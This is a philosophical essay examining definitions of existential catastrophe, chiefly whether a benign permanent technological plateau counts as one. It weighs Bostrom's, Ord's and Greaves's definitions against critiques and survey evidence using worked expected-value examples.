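The letter is good evidence of what Bostrom hopes for, but it does not show that his definition requires the same hope. Technological maturity is a set of capabilities, and a mature civilisation might use them quite differently. The letter still matters because Bostrom measures a catastrophe by the future it prevents, and his picture of that future is why he thinks so much would be lost in the plateau. A reader who does not find that future appealing has less reason to call the plateau a catastrophe.

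Torres's conclusion goes much too far. Extinction and permanent tyranny are also existential catastrophes in the canonical sense, and someone who rejects every kind of posthuman utopia can still want to prevent both. At most, the argument removes the reason to worry about futures like the benign plateau, where the only possible complaint is the loss of utopia.

Torres also asks whom the utopia is for. In the Truthdig article, Torres accuses researchers at the Future of Humanity Institute of speaking for humanity while ignoring Muslim, Afrofuturist, feminist and disabled people's ideas of a good future, along with the interests of other animals. Torres traces "economic productivity and control over nature" to Francis Bacon's ambition to master nature and to the capitalist aim of maximising output. A defender can answer that productivity and control are only means, which people with very different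 aims could use. This answer is incomplete because people who want a different relationship with nature would have to live through the long period of invention needed to acquire those means.

The article's prediction that the pursuit of utopia will trample most of humanity has weaker support. Its main example is a company hired by OpenAI that paid Kenyan workers as little as $1.32 an hour to sort through violent and abusive material. The case may show that people with grand aims can treat others badly while pursuing them, but the workers' pay has no bearing on whether Bostrom's definition is a good one.

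### Which premises the verdict on the plateau needs

Neither the pillars nor the utopia are quite what one needs in order to conclude that a benign plateau would be a near-total loss. The conclusion follows from five premises:

- Well-being adds up, so that twice as many equally good lives are twice as good.
- The date of a life makes no difference to its value.
- Creating a happy person makes the world better.
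- The lives of digital or enhanced people count fully.
- Only advanced technology can support the enormous numbers involved.

With these five premises, we can compare the plateau's 10^16 lives with the mature future's 10^52. We can then drop one premise at a time, keeping the other four, to see what changes.

Suppose that each extra life adds slightly less value than the one before, so that the value of the future approaches a ceiling. One simple formula is V = n/(n + k), where n is the number of future lives and k is the number at which the future reaches half its maximum value. If k is a trillion (10^12), the plateau reaches 99.99 per cent of the maximum, so stagnation loses almost no value while extinction loses all of it. If k is 10^40, the plateau reaches only about 10^-24 of the maximum, and stagnation is again a near-total loss. Diminishing value therefore makes stagnation much less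 bad than extinction only if the decline starts early enough.

One could also judge a future by its average well-being. The plateau is then as good as the mature future if its people live equally well, so the only remaining reason to regret it is the transhumanist one, that enhanced lives would have been better. Extinction would be bad for the average to the extent that it cut lives short and prevented better ones. But both of these views give up adding up well-being across lives, and it is hard to see why the good that one new happy life does should depend, as they imply, on facts about people who lived thousands of years ago.

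If later lives are discounted by 1 per cent a year, technological maturity still outweighs the plateau unless maturity is far away. The discount makes most of the 10^52 lives negligible, because they are billions of years away. But a single star could power 10^25 machine minds, 10^16 times the plateau's billion people, and the discount would take about 3,700 years to cancel a factor of that size. If humanity could reach maturity in a thousand years, the mature future would still outweigh the plateau by a factor of several hundred billion. The discount favours the plateau much more if machine minds do not count, because ships would take a long time to reach many habitable planets.

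Under the same discount, extinction is a smaller loss but still a terrible one. At 1 per cent a year, an endless future with a constant population counts for as much as about a hundred undiscounted years, and extinction would destroy at least that. However, the case for discounting lives in this way is weak, because an illness is just as painful in a later century. It makes sense to discount the distant future because it may never arrive, but that discount reflects how likely the future is, not how much the people in it matter.

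Dropping the premise that creating happy people makes the world better has a larger effect. All the lives that the plateau fails to create stop counting as a loss, and so do nearly all the lives that extinction would prevent. But extinction still kills some eight billion people, while the plateau harms nobody now alive if maturity is centuries away, so extinction is then far worse than the plateau.

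There is an exception if mature technology is about to arrive and would let everyone now alive live for ten thousand years. If technology stagnated instead, a person with forty years left would get only 0.4 per cent of that time. Even someone who cares only about existing people would then have to regard stagnation as nearly as great a loss as death. How bad stagnation would be therefore depends on a forecast of technology as well as on the choice of ethical theory.

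The premise about digital and enhanced people attracts the most criticism but has little effect on the argument. Even without any machine minds, the plateau would have only 10^-16 of the total, because so many ordinary people could live on other planets. If each digital life counted as a billionth of a biological one, the total would fall from 10^52 to 10^43 and the plateau's share would be 10^-27.

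Space settlement might be impossible even for a mature civilisation, which would weaken the premise about technology. Even then, a civilisation that stayed on the plateau would lose the 5 × 10^32 lives that machine minds powered by the Sun could live. But if settlement is impossible and machine minds do not count, no civilisation can have more than the Earth's 10^16 lives, and the plateau loses only the improvement that better technology would have made to their quality.

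Alternatively, less advanced technology might be enough. A civilisation that stopped inventing as soon as it had slow starships would be permanently stagnant by Bostrom's criterion. Yet if one star in a thousand has a habitable planet, the hundred billion or so stars of our galaxy could give it 10^24 lives, a hundred million times as many as the plateau. Most of the difference between these two stagnant civilisations comes from leaving the Earth. A forum post, *Longtermist (especially x-risk) terminology has biasing assumptions*, similarly argues that Bostrom's own examples of stagnation all confine humanity to one planet, where it will die out much sooner than it might have done. The post therefore suggests treating such states as a kind of premature extinction. On this account, technological maturity is a rather indirect measure of what is lost.

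The judgment that permanent technological stagnation would be an existential catastrophe does not require posthumans or computer simulations, though critics have concentrated on them. It depends much more on whether well-being adds up without limit and whether creating happy people makes the world better. These are old problems in ethics, and people who aren't transhumanists can take either side. Extinction would cut short about eight billion lives whichever of these premises one rejects, so the disagreement about values is mostly about stagnation.

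### What philosophers and the public think

Cremer and Kemp cite two surveys to show that the techno-utopian approach is unusual. In a survey of philosophers, 23.6 per cent identified with consequentialism, the view that only consequences make an act right or wrong. Total utilitarians must be fewer, since total utilitarianism is one kind of consequentialism. In a 2007 survey of 760 members of the World Transhumanist Association, 90 per cent were male and the median age was between 30 and 33.

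The 2020 PhilPapers survey of philosophers has superseded the first figure. But no count of consequentialists can measure support for the premises above. Someone who thinks it wrong to kill one person to save five is not a consequentialist, but may still believe that 10^52 happy lives would be a better outcome than 10^16. A consequentialist may also deny that creating people has any value. The transhumanist figures describe who joined an association, and as Cremer and Kemp acknowledge, nobody knows how many people outside it would accept some or all of its ideas.

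*The Psychology of Existential Risk* (Schubert, Caviola and Faber, 2019) reports the best-known experiments on public opinion. In a comparison adapted from Parfit, participants ranked three outcomes: no catastrophe, a catastrophe that kills 80 per cent of the world's population, and one that kills everybody. Those who ranked them in that order, from best to worst, then said whether the difference was greater between the first two outcomes or the last two. People who chose the last two thought extinction uniquely bad, meaning much worse than a disaster from which humanity could recover.

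Different groups of participants read different versions. In one, the victims were zebras. In another, the catastrophe made people sterile and killed no one. A third included a reminder that humanity could have a long future if it survived, even after a catastrophe. In the "utopia" version, surviving humans would live for a very long time in a future better than today "in every conceivable way", without war, crime, depression or sadness. The table gives the percentage who thought extinction was uniquely bad, among participants who ranked the outcomes in the expected order.

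| Version | British public | US public | Oxford students | People devoted to reducing existential risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 23 | 19 | 37 | 86 |
| Zebras | 44 | 35 | – | – |
| Sterility | 47 | 29 | – | – |
| Reminder of the long term | 50 | 39 | – | – |
| Utopia | 77 | 67 | 77 | 95 |

The samples contained 1,251, 855, 196 and 71 people respectively. With the plain wording, ordinary participants clearly disagreed with the specialists, which fits what Cremer and Kemp suspect. But adding a few sentences about the future turned the minority who found extinction uniquely bad into a large majority. Schubert and colleagues doubt that answers to the plain wording reflect people's considered views, partly because participants who scored higher on a test of reflective thinking were more likely to find extinction uniquely bad. This is suggestive, though people who do well on such a test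 may differ from others in many ways.

The utopia result is weak evidence that the public shares Bostrom's view of stagnation. The text did not mention posthumans, other planets, machine minds or population size. It described a very long future in which people are happy, safe and at peace, and a benign plateau could match nearly all of this except the promise that life would be better in every conceivable way. Participants who wanted to save that future from extinction might have been content with the plateau. The utopia version also described extinction as destroying all human knowledge and culture, which the plain version did not, so some of the change may come from that darker description.

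A direct test would add another outcome, in which humanity lives well for a billion years but never develops mature technology. Participants could then say whether this outcome is further in value from utopia or from extinction. Bostrom's arithmetic implies that it is vastly further from utopia. Schubert and colleagues did not ask this, and they say that they studied only extinction, not the other kinds of existential risk.

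Their first study is more useful on the premise about creating people. They asked 183 Americans whether the world becomes better when a happy person comes into existence, on a scale from 1 (definitely not) to 7 (definitely). The average answer was 4.45, close to the midpoint. In the Truthdig article, Torres supposes most people would agree that it is no moral catastrophe if vast numbers of digital people are never born. The survey average does not refute this, but it does not suggest that the public firmly rejects the value of new lives either. Cremer and Kemp themselves report that another study by Caviola and colleagues found support for adding future people in some contexts but not in others.

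Coleman, Caviola and colleagues (2026), in *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction*, surveyed people in the United States and China. In the survey, 68.6 per cent of 185 Americans and 69.9 per cent of 143 Chinese participants said that extinction within the next hundred years would be bad. Most of the others called it neither good nor bad, and between 6 and 10 per cent in each country called it good. These majorities are large, but one might have expected near-universal agreement that extinction would be bad.

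Participants' reasons for thinking extinction bad are more relevant to the plateau. The three they endorsed most strongly were that extinction would destroy all human progress, violate our duty to protect future generations, and cause pain to those who died. A benign plateau would keep the progress already made, protect an enormous number of future generations, and cause no painful deaths. One could argue that it betrays future generations by denying them better lives, or that "progress" includes progress still to come. Even so, the plateau largely lacks what participants most disliked about extinction.

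Coleman and colleagues also tested something close to strong longtermism. The median American put the chance of extinction this century at 5 per cent, but thought it would have to be 30 per cent before prevention should become society's highest priority. In a separate study, 251 Americans ranked eight social issues, and on average extinction came sixth, behind healthcare, poverty, education, homelessness, and law and order. Ten to fifteen minutes of training in expected value did not change people's priorities. Someone who believed that 10^52 lives were at stake, and multiplied that number by the probability of extinction, would make prevention the highest priority at a risk well below 30 per cent. We cannot tell from the answers whether participants rejected the numbers, rejected the multiplication, or had never thought about either.

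Two other studies bear more closely on stagnation. In *Preferences for the long-term continuation of humanity*, by Coleman, Caviola and colleagues, people preferred a longer human history with fewer people alive at a time, such as a million people for 300,000 years, to a shorter one. They seem to value humanity's continued existence separately from the well-being it contains. This preference supports choosing the plateau over extinction, since the plateau would last for a billion years, but not over a mature civilisation that might last much longer.

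*Greens or Space Invaders*, a set of social psychology studies, comes closest to comparing a plateau with technological utopia. In the first study, 124 people imagined an ecological city, a high-technology city or an ordinary day in their own lives. The ecological city had clean energy, plenty of plants and animals, and "just enough to share so that nobody lives in poverty". The high-technology city had immense energy sources, and robots that met almost every human need and desire. Across the studies, people associated the ecological society with warmth and positive emotions, and those who liked it tended to want to work for social change. The high-technology society produced little motivation even in people who liked it.

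The participants would not necessarily choose a plateau. The ecological city uses advanced sustainable technology, and nobody told them that invention would stop there. The researchers also suggest that people may feel less need to work for a high-technology future because they expect it to come anyway. Their paper mentions earlier research by Hornsey and colleagues that bears more directly on Bostrom's benchmark. When asked about their ideal society, people in several countries tended to place qualities such as friendliness and technological advance about 70 to 80 per cent of the way from total absence to total presence, and few wanted the maximum. Technological maturity means getting close to the feasible maximum, so it seems to be a minority ideal, although people marking a scale are probably not thinking about the limits of physics.

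The surveys support Cremer and Kemp's claim that strong longtermist priorities are rare, and they give some support to their guess about stagnation. The surveys do not support the idea that the public is indifferent to a very long and very good future.

### Does it matter if few people agree?

Cremer and Kemp accept that the popularity of a moral view does not make it true or false. Their argument is about power, and they quote the political theorist Hélène Landemore's notion of an elite, a group that has decision-making powers and that one would be unlikely to get by picking people at random from the population. Researchers on existential risk work mostly in Oxford, Cambridge and the San Francisco Bay Area, and very rich donors fund much of their work. Their ideas have also reached policymakers. Existential risk has appeared in a major report by the UN Secretary-General, and a London think-tank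 has passed researchers' advice to the British government. If such a group builds its own ideals into the definition of the worst risks, those ideals may influence policy without anyone having debated them.

One reply is that the same complaint would apply to the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN body that assesses climate science. Its contributors are disproportionately Western, male and highly educated, and they probably care more about the environment than the average voter does. Few people would replace them with a random sample of the public. Supporters of Cremer and Kemp answer that citizens' assemblies on climate change do not replace scientists, since the members hear scientific evidence and then deliberate about what to do. They add that the IPCC works by consensus and involves governments from around the world.

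The analogy with the IPCC is a much better defence of the field's estimates of probability than of its standard of value. Specialists in ice sheets know things about them that other people do not, so it would be foolish to settle how fast the ice will melt by a popular vote. Researchers on existential risk can claim similar authority about the probability of an asteroid impact. Whether a contented civilisation that never leaves the Earth would be a disaster is a different sort of question. Philosophers have thought about it more than most people, which should count for something, but they disagree with one another.

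Another reply is that moral minorities have often been right. Benjamin Lay campaigned against slavery in the eighteenth century, when most people around him accepted it, and Jeremy Bentham and John Stuart Mill held views that shocked their contemporaries. Their being unrepresentative was a poor argument against them, but this gives the techno-utopian approach little support. Far more minorities have had foolish or terrible ideas, so being in a minority is weak evidence either way.

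Some critics add that Bentham argued for reducing his own privileges, while the techno-utopian vision appeals to billionaires. Defenders respond that the money has gone mainly to work on pandemics, nuclear war and AI, and that poor countries suffered badly from Covid-19 and would benefit from better preparation. Both sides have a point about who gains from the research, but that does not help decide whether a benign plateau is a near-total loss.

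Wider consultation might not always favour the critics, either. Cremer and Kemp write that people who value virtue, freedom or equality need not find a long-term future without industry abhorrent. In the forum discussion of their paper, one commenter replied that such a future would have a child and infant mortality rate of 48.6 per cent, and that this was abhorrent enough. Most parents would presumably agree. The benign plateau avoids this objection only because its people have reasonably good medicine. Voters might therefore accept a comfortable plateau but reject a pre-industrial one, which would show that they care about how good life is, not about technology as such.

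Another complaint in that discussion was that the paper does not address how to include future generations in a democratic process. They would be the people most affected, but there is no neutral way to consult them, because who they are depends on what we choose. They might be glad of our choice whether it left them human on a technological plateau or made them posthuman. Cremer and Kemp prefer to focus on *Homo sapiens* partly because researchers can ask existing people what they want. That is an advantage, but it gives the present generation a very large say over everyone else's future.

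The remaining argument is that nobody knows which moral theory is correct, so relying on only one seems reckless. This uncertainty does not automatically favour the plateau. Suppose a person gives total utilitarianism a probability of 1 per cent and otherwise thinks that only people now alive count. If they put both theories on the same scale and take the expected value, a 1 per cent chance of 10^52 lives is worth 10^50 lives, which vastly outweighs the interests of the eight billion people now alive. Cremer and Kemp regard this tendency as a problem with the method. A different method would give each theory a share of the votes in proportion to its probability, so total utilitarianism would get one vote in a hundred however many lives were at stake. Moral uncertainty supports Cremer and Kemp's case only if something like the second method is right, and philosophers have not agreed on how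 to compare moral theories.

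## Whether a more neutral definition escapes the objection

People who disagree about posthuman life, or about the value of creating happy people, could still share a definition of existential catastrophe that left those questions open. One way to do this is to drop technological maturity and define an existential catastrophe only as the loss of most of the good in humanity's future. Everyone can then apply their own view of what is good. The philosopher Toby Ord, formerly Bostrom's colleague at the Future of Humanity Institute, helped write the two best-known definitions of this kind.

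### Humanity's long-term potential

*The precipice* (Ord, 2020) defines an existential catastrophe as the destruction of humanity's long-term potential, which means "getting locked into a bad set of futures". There are three kinds: extinction, which leaves no people; unrecoverable collapse, which leaves no civilisation; and unrecoverable dystopia, in which civilisation survives but can never escape a terrible form with little or no value. None of these descriptions mentions the most advanced technology possible, and people living well on a technological plateau do not obviously fit any of them.

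But he still includes the plateau. He argues that if our potential greatly exceeds the present state of civilisation, then merely making that state permanent would be an existential catastrophe, such as by irrevocably deciding to give up further technological progress. He compares this to parents who choose not to educate their child. The child does not suffer at the time, but may lose most of the life she could have had. The comparison is persuasive because almost everyone agrees that children need an education, but there is much less agreement about what a contented civilisation would be missing.

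Ord deliberately does not say how the range of futures open to us determines our potential. In *If Now Isn't the Most Influential Time Ever, When Is?*, a review of Ord's book, Kritika Maheshwari points out that the full range includes futures of genocide and mass suffering. If our potential were the full range, extinction would be bad partly because it ruled out atrocities. She suggests counting only the good futures, or speaking of "positive potential". Either change requires a judgement about which futures are good. In *Existential risks are not just about humanity*, MichaelA (2020) reads Ord as already including such a judgement. On this reading, our potential is our ability to bring about or protect "whatever turns out to be of value", including the welfare of other animals.

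Ord does not think we know yet what will turn out to be of value, so he proposes that humanity first reach existential security, a state in which existential risk is low and stays low. *What is existential security*, a forum post, explains that the risk has to stay low because even a small annual risk adds up. At one in a thousand a year, humanity would have only about a 1 in 22,000 chance of lasting ten thousand years. Once humanity is safe, it can begin what Ord calls the Long Reflection, a period in which people take their time to work out what the best future would be. They need not reach certainty or unanimity. According to a review of the book in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, Ord thinks they could at least work out how much agreement is enough. Only then would humanity set about achieving its potential.

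### A large fraction of expected value

*Existential Risk and Existential Hope* (Cotton-Barratt and Ord, 2015) gives an older definition, under which an existential catastrophe is an event that causes "the loss of a large fraction of expected value", where value is whatever we care about and want in the world.

Cotton-Barratt and Ord proposed their definition because Bostrom's word "permanent" creates a difficulty. A totalitarian regime might take over the world and leave humanity only a slight chance of ever escaping. If we deny that this is an existential catastrophe, we leave out exactly the sort of event that the concept should help us to avoid. But if we call it one and humanity later escapes, the loss was not permanent. On the new definition, the takeover is a catastrophe whatever happens later, because it makes a good future much less likely. If the regime then removes the last chance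 of escape, humanity suffers a second existential catastrophe. If people do escape, Cotton-Barratt and Ord call that an "existential eucatastrophe", an event that leaves expected value much higher than before.

This may already have happened. A commenter on the forum version of *Existential Risk and Existential Hope* suggested the prehistoric eruption of the Toba volcano as an example. On a disputed account, it left only about a thousand breeding pairs of humans. Bostrom would not count it as an existential catastrophe, because humanity recovered. The commenter doubted that it met the new definition either, but it would if the eruption had made humanity's survival much less likely at the time. In that case, our ancestors would have lived through an existential catastrophe and then, some generations later, had an equally large stroke of luck.

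More importantly for the plateau, the new definition changes the baseline for measuring a loss. Cotton-Barratt and Ord say that Bostrom compares us with "the most optimistic potential we could reach", so that failing to gain something wonderful is itself a catastrophe. They instead compare our prospects after an event with our prospects just before it. If life might have arisen on a planet but never does, Bostrom's comparison implies a catastrophe lasting billions of years. They find it more natural to say that a piece of good fortune failed to occur.

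Suppose that settling space is worth 100, a benign plateau 20 and extinction 0. The plateau is 80 per cent worse than the best future, whatever the odds, but how it compares with the expected future depends on how likely each outcome was. An optimist who gives settlement a 50 per cent chance, the plateau 30 per cent and extinction 20 per cent expects a value of 56, and would lose 64 per cent of that if the plateau became certain. A pessimist who gives settlement 1 per cent, the plateau 79 per cent and extinction 20 per cent expects a value of 16.8, so a guaranteed plateau would be a gain. The two therefore disagree about whether the plateau is a catastrophe, even though they value each outcome the same.

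A plateau may also not be an event, since progress could slow down over many centuries without anybody deciding to stop it. Greaves says that founding the first self-sufficient space colony would naturally count as an event, while never founding one is "a non-event in the literal sense". Greaves adds that something that made settlement far less likely could still be a catastrophe. Similarly, three successive setbacks might each destroy 40 per cent of the remaining expected value. Together they would leave only about 22 per cent, though none would have destroyed even half of the value remaining at the time. We can avoid this result by treating the whole decline as one event, but then we need a rule for where events begin and end.

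### Three readings of "potential"

Greaves asks whether the concept of "potential" adds anything to that of expected value. She objects to defining humanity's potential as the value of the best future still possible, because hardly anything ever becomes strictly impossible. Even after extinction, a freak quantum fluctuation could in principle reassemble humanity atom by atom, so on this definition extinction would not reduce our potential.

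She also raises an objection based on a less exotic version of the regime. A global dictatorship has the technology and organisation to last until humanity dies out, but there is about a 1 per cent chance that someone will overthrow it. The best possible future is still as good as it was before the dictator came to power, so if potential meant the best possible future, the takeover would not have reduced it, which is absurd. The takeover has made the good futures very unlikely. To account for this, we need to weight each future by its probability, and potential then becomes expected value.

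A third possibility is that potential means the value we could expect if humanity followed the best possible course of action. Greaves rejects this because many existential catastrophes are catastrophic only if we don't expect humanity to act well. A dictator, for example, is part of humanity, and the best course of action would presumably include his resignation, so on this definition his dictatorship doesn't threaten our potential. She concludes that "potential" is defensible when it means expected value, but that it would be less confusing to say "expected value".

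This conclusion matters a great deal for a plateau that people have chosen. Suppose they can resume research whenever they like, but are so content that there is only one chance in a thousand they ever will. The best future open to them is as good as ever, and so is the future they would reach by acting for the best. But if potential means expected value, and a mature future would contain 10^52 lives, they have lost nearly all their potential. In ordinary speech, someone gifted at the piano who prefers gardening still has the potential to be a pianist. Greaves has good reason to depart from ordinary speech, because otherwise the dictatorship would not count as an existential catastrophe. But the expected-value meaning also implies that a free people can cause an existential catastrophe simply by being satisfied with what they have.

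Greaves prefers to define existential catastrophe as the permanent loss of a large fraction of the expected value of humanity. She adds "permanent" because of an imaginary case in which a sadist creates and tortures more people this century than we expect to live after the year 2200, then dies, and life returns to normal. This could destroy as much expected value as extinction, but she would rather exclude it because the cases that worry people in the real world lower the value of the whole future. That is a reasonable way to direct attention, but it also means that brief suffering on an astronomical scale would not be an existential catastrophe, while a comfortable plateau that never ended might be.

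### One test and three sets of values

In simplified form, Greaves counts an event C as an existential catastrophe if

E[V] − E[V given C] > α(E[V] − E[V given X]).

E[V] is the expected value of the future as things stand, and E[V given C] is its expected value if C happens. X is the immediate and painless extinction of humanity. The left-hand side is therefore the expected value we lose if C happens, and the right-hand side is a large fraction, α, of what we would lose if X happened. Both sides are differences, so adding the same amount to the value of every future changes neither of them, and nobody has to decide where zero lies on the scale.

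If "given" means updating on the news that an event has happened, an event can appear to cause damage that it only reveals. Suppose a dictatorship has secretly made itself permanent, and its subjects, who had hoped to overthrow it, find out. Anyone who updates on their discovery will expect a much worse future, but the damage came from the takeover, not the discovery. Greaves therefore prefers a method called counterfactual imaging, which considers what the discovery would bring about rather than what it would reveal. The choice of method makes no difference in the cases below, where the event itself brings about the outcome.

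Let α be 0.5, and let the present odds be 50 per cent for space settlement, 30 per cent for a benign plateau and 20 per cent for extinction. Event C makes the plateau certain. The table shows the test's results for three people who agree on these odds but value the outcomes differently.

| Value of settlement, plateau and extinction | Expected value now | Loss needed for a catastrophe | Loss if the plateau becomes certain |
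|---|---|---|---|
| 10^52, 10^16, 0 | 5 × 10^51 | 2.5 × 10^51 | Almost 5 × 10^51 |
| 100, 90, 0 | 77 | 38.5 | −13 (a gain) |
| −100, −1, 0 | −50.3 | −25.15 | −49.3 (a gain) |

The first person uses Bostrom's population estimates and adds up lives without limit. Nearly all the expected value then comes from settling space, which a guaranteed plateau would rule out, so the definition classes the plateau as a catastrophe. The second person thinks a plateau would be nearly as good as settling space, and values them at 90 and 100. With a 50% chance of settlement and a 30% chance of a plateau, the future is currently worth 0.5 × 100 + 0.3 × 90 = 77. A guaranteed plateau would raise this to 90 by removing the risk of extinction, so the same definition, applied to the same forecast, classes the plateau as an improvement.

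Values like the second person's are not eccentric. *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026), a paper from the research organisation Forethought, describes a "common-sense utopia" in which a hundred billion people at a time live wonderfully happy and free lives, there is very little animal suffering, and the Earth is a natural paradise. The paper suggests that this has at least a significant fraction of the value of the best possible future. It would seem wrong, for example, to give up a guarantee of it for a 0.1 per cent chance of something even better and a 99.9 per cent chance of painless extinction. This utopia is not quite a plateau, because science and technology continue to advance. For someone who maximises expected value, the intuition about the gamble also implies only that the utopia is worth at least a thousandth of the best future, though that is still vastly more than the 10^-36 that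 Bostrom's figures would give a plateau.

The third person expects that humanity will do more harm than good and that settling space will spread the harm, perhaps because of factory farming or because they give suffering much more weight than happiness. For this person, extinction now would be an improvement, so the loss needed for a catastrophe is negative, at −25.15. An event that changes nothing causes a loss of zero, which is greater than −25.15, so it counts as a catastrophe. So does an event that raises the expected value from −50.3 to −30, although this person would welcome it.

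Greaves avoids this breakdown by assuming that premature extinction would be enormously bad. She accepts that this is controversial, since person-affecting views and views that strongly prioritize preventing suffering may not support it. If the assumption is false, she says, we need another benchmark. For someone who wants humanity to go extinct because of how it treats animals, she suggests a benchmark based only on the intrinsic value of human lives. She thinks even people who do not mind extinction will want a word for something like a permanent totalitarian takeover.

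A simpler fix is to ignore the minus sign and require a loss of at least 25.15. The third person can then say that settling space would be an existential catastrophe, which is presumably what they believe. But this does not help someone who expects the good and bad futures to nearly cancel out. Suppose a good future worth 100 and a bad one worth −99.8 are equally likely. The expected value is 0.1, so half the loss from extinction is only 0.05. Moving a tenth of a percentage point of probability from the good future to the bad one would lower the expected value by about 0.2 and count as an existential catastrophe.

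The second person could easily end up in this position too. *Beyond Existential Risk* argues that even if there is a limit to how good the future can be, there is none to how bad it can be. About 10^22 star systems are within reach, and someone could fill all of them with misery. If the best future is worth 100, *Beyond Existential Risk* implies that the worst could be −10^24. A 1 in 10^22 chance of that outcome would lower the expected value by 100, from 77 to −23. The definition may therefore stop working for people who find the plateau nearly as good as settlement because value has a ceiling, unless they also have a view about very bad futures.

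The formula is neutral about technology, but its users have to believe that humanity's survival is clearly good on balance. If they do, their values determine the verdict on the plateau. Cremer and Kemp's complaint that Bostrom puts a benign future in the worst category does not apply to this formula, because it doesn't categorize any future until someone supplies the values.

### Old visions in the examples

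Cremer and Kemp doubt that this neutrality holds in practice. They observe that the last chapter of Ord's book dwells on space expansion, and other readers noticed this too. The New York Review of Books describes descendants who colonise entire galaxies and explore modes of thought beyond our understanding. Ord also treats the galaxies that recede beyond our reach each year as a reduction in our potential. Anyone who doesn't want humanity to settle other galaxies would not consider their departure a loss.

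Cremer and Kemp make a similar point about unrecoverable collapse, by which Ord means a permanent return to life without agriculture. They object that he does not explain why agriculture, cities, writing and states would bring us closer to our potential. A defender could mention medicine, but would then have to argue for a view about what makes life good.

The rest of the evidence is more mixed. In *The Long Reflection*, a 2020 magazine extract from the book, Ord writes about ending persecution, political inequality and the mistreatment of billions of animals in the meat industry, and about building a society that is "truly just and humane". He expects invention and abundance to help, but people could do all this without leaving the Earth. He also considers a world dystopian if it forever fails to recognise some serious injustice. By that standard, a plateau that was delightful for people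 but dreadful for farm animals would be a catastrophe, largely regardless of its level of technology.

Greaves's examples are also less techno-utopian than the objection suggests. She lists a war or pandemic that reduces humanity to subsistence forever, a tyranny under which most people live badly, and climate change that permanently shrinks the population the Earth can support. Someone with no interest in space could regret all of these. She says that humans matter especially because no other species has a realistic prospect of settling space, but she also mentions their greater capacity for well-being.

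Examples show what values an author has put into a definition, and another author can put in different values. But most people learn what a term covers from its examples rather than its formal definition. A minister who reads about galaxies in a book's last chapter will probably conclude that reducing existential risk means reaching them.

Cremer and Kemp go further and argue that neutral wording may be worse than Bostrom's, because it can hide an author's values even from the author. Bostrom at least says that he wants technological maturity, so readers can disagree with him. The odds in the table show how this might happen. The first person counts the plateau as an existential catastrophe and puts the total risk at 20 + 30 = 50 per cent, while the second does not count it and puts the risk at 20 per cent. They agree on how likely each outcome is, but anyone who hears only the two totals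 will think the first person is much more alarmed about the future. Ord estimates the risk over the next hundred years at one in six, and a reader who would be happy with a plateau cannot tell from that figure alone how much of the risk to worry about.

This objection is a good reason not to publish a single figure, but it doesn't count against the definition. Authors can give separate probabilities for extinction, tyranny and stagnation and let readers apply their own values. The alternative is to replace the definition's evaluative words with descriptive ones. Greaves notes that anyone who does this relies on their own beliefs about which events are bad, so people with other beliefs will find that the new definition misses the point. Technological maturity looks like such a replacement. Under Bostrom's criterion for stagnation, people who disagree about whether a plateau is bad can still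 agree that it is an existential catastrophe. Under an expected-value definition, they would disagree about that too, but agree that existential catastrophes are bad. Greaves doubts that either definition makes discussion easier. The expected-value definition is at least less misleading, because the word "catastrophe" suggests something bad.

### Protecting a potential that nobody has defined

Ord's plan appears circular, because the Long Reflection would establish what our potential is only after we had protected it. Cremer and Kemp ask how we could know we had reached existential security without yet knowing what we were supposed to secure.

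A world government could end the danger from engineered diseases and new weapons by permanently halting research. This would make extinction very unlikely and the plateau certain. The first person in the table would say humanity had lost almost everything, while the second would say it was finally safe. Ord's plan gives us no way to decide between them until after the Long Reflection, and by then the research would already have stopped.

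Cremer and Kemp provide most of the reply. Hardly anyone would want to live through a nuclear winter, and an asteroid strike could remove many futures that seem good on very different views. We can recognise such losses without a complete theory of our potential, just as a trustee can protect a child's inheritance from thieves before anyone knows how the child will want to spend it. The survey by Coleman and colleagues showed that people don't all agree about extinction, but there is enough agreement to begin with.

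The reply works much less well for the plateau. People oppose extinction for different reasons. Cremer and Kemp cite the philosopher Elizabeth Finneron-Burns, who thinks extinction would be wrong because of the suffering and trauma it could cause, not because it would prevent future people from being born. Her reasons do not apply to a peaceful plateau, so choosing between a safe plateau and riskier technological development requires asking what the future is for.

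Choices like the trustee's come up well before existential security. Cremer and Kemp point out that a transhumanist sees a risk in slowing technological progress, while others see one in speeding it up. Keeping every option open, as Ord might suggest, would not avoid such choices, because nobody wants to keep open the option of a permanent dystopia, and excluding dystopias requires deciding which futures are dystopian. Cremer and Kemp also ask who "we" are when Ord writes that if we reach safety "we will have time to think".

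The critics are right that a neutral definition is impossible, but they make the problem sound more general than it is. Telescopes that look for asteroids and better locks on laboratories that store dangerous viruses do not interfere with anybody's utopia. Even the conflict over the pace of technology is partly about whether a delay would be permanent. Ord estimates that we lose about one part in five billion of the galaxies each year to the expansion of the universe. Ten thousand years of reflection would therefore lose us about two millionths of the total. Someone who longs to settle the galaxies and someone who would rather stay at home could both accept a delay of that length, and they would have to disagree only if one of them wanted to make it permanent.

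### How large is a large fraction?

The last objection is that the definitions are too vague for scientific use. Cremer and Kemp ask how severe the destruction of our potential must be, how much expected value must be lost, and how likely the loss must be to last. Ord says only that most of our potential must be gone, with very little remaining, and he deliberately leaves the threshold vague. Greaves suggests that α might be 90 per cent but that 50 per cent would also be reasonable. She sees the vagueness as a merit because the concept itself is vague.

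Other people's thresholds vary even more. In the forum discussion *How likely do you think it is that the overall value of the future will be drastically less than it could have been*, one participant apparently regarded a loss of 10 per cent of the future's value as an existential catastrophe. Another replied that some longtermists would consider getting the other 90 per cent a triumph, and that people answering a survey might take "drastic" to mean 30 or 50 per cent. The participant in the discussion of Nesov's post would call only losses of more than about 99.999 per cent existential.

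For someone who accepts Bostrom's population figures, the choice of threshold doesn't matter, because a plateau that is certain to happen destroys all but about 2 × 10^-36 of the expected value and is therefore a catastrophe at any threshold that anyone has proposed. The choice does matter for people who give the plateau a middling value. With the odds in the table, and with settlement worth 100 and extinction 0, a certain plateau is a catastrophe at α = 0.5 if it is worth less than about 29, and at α = 0.9 if it is worth less than about 5. A person who values the plateau at 20 would therefore call it a catastrophe at the first threshold but not at the second, and the concept gives them no basis for choosing α.

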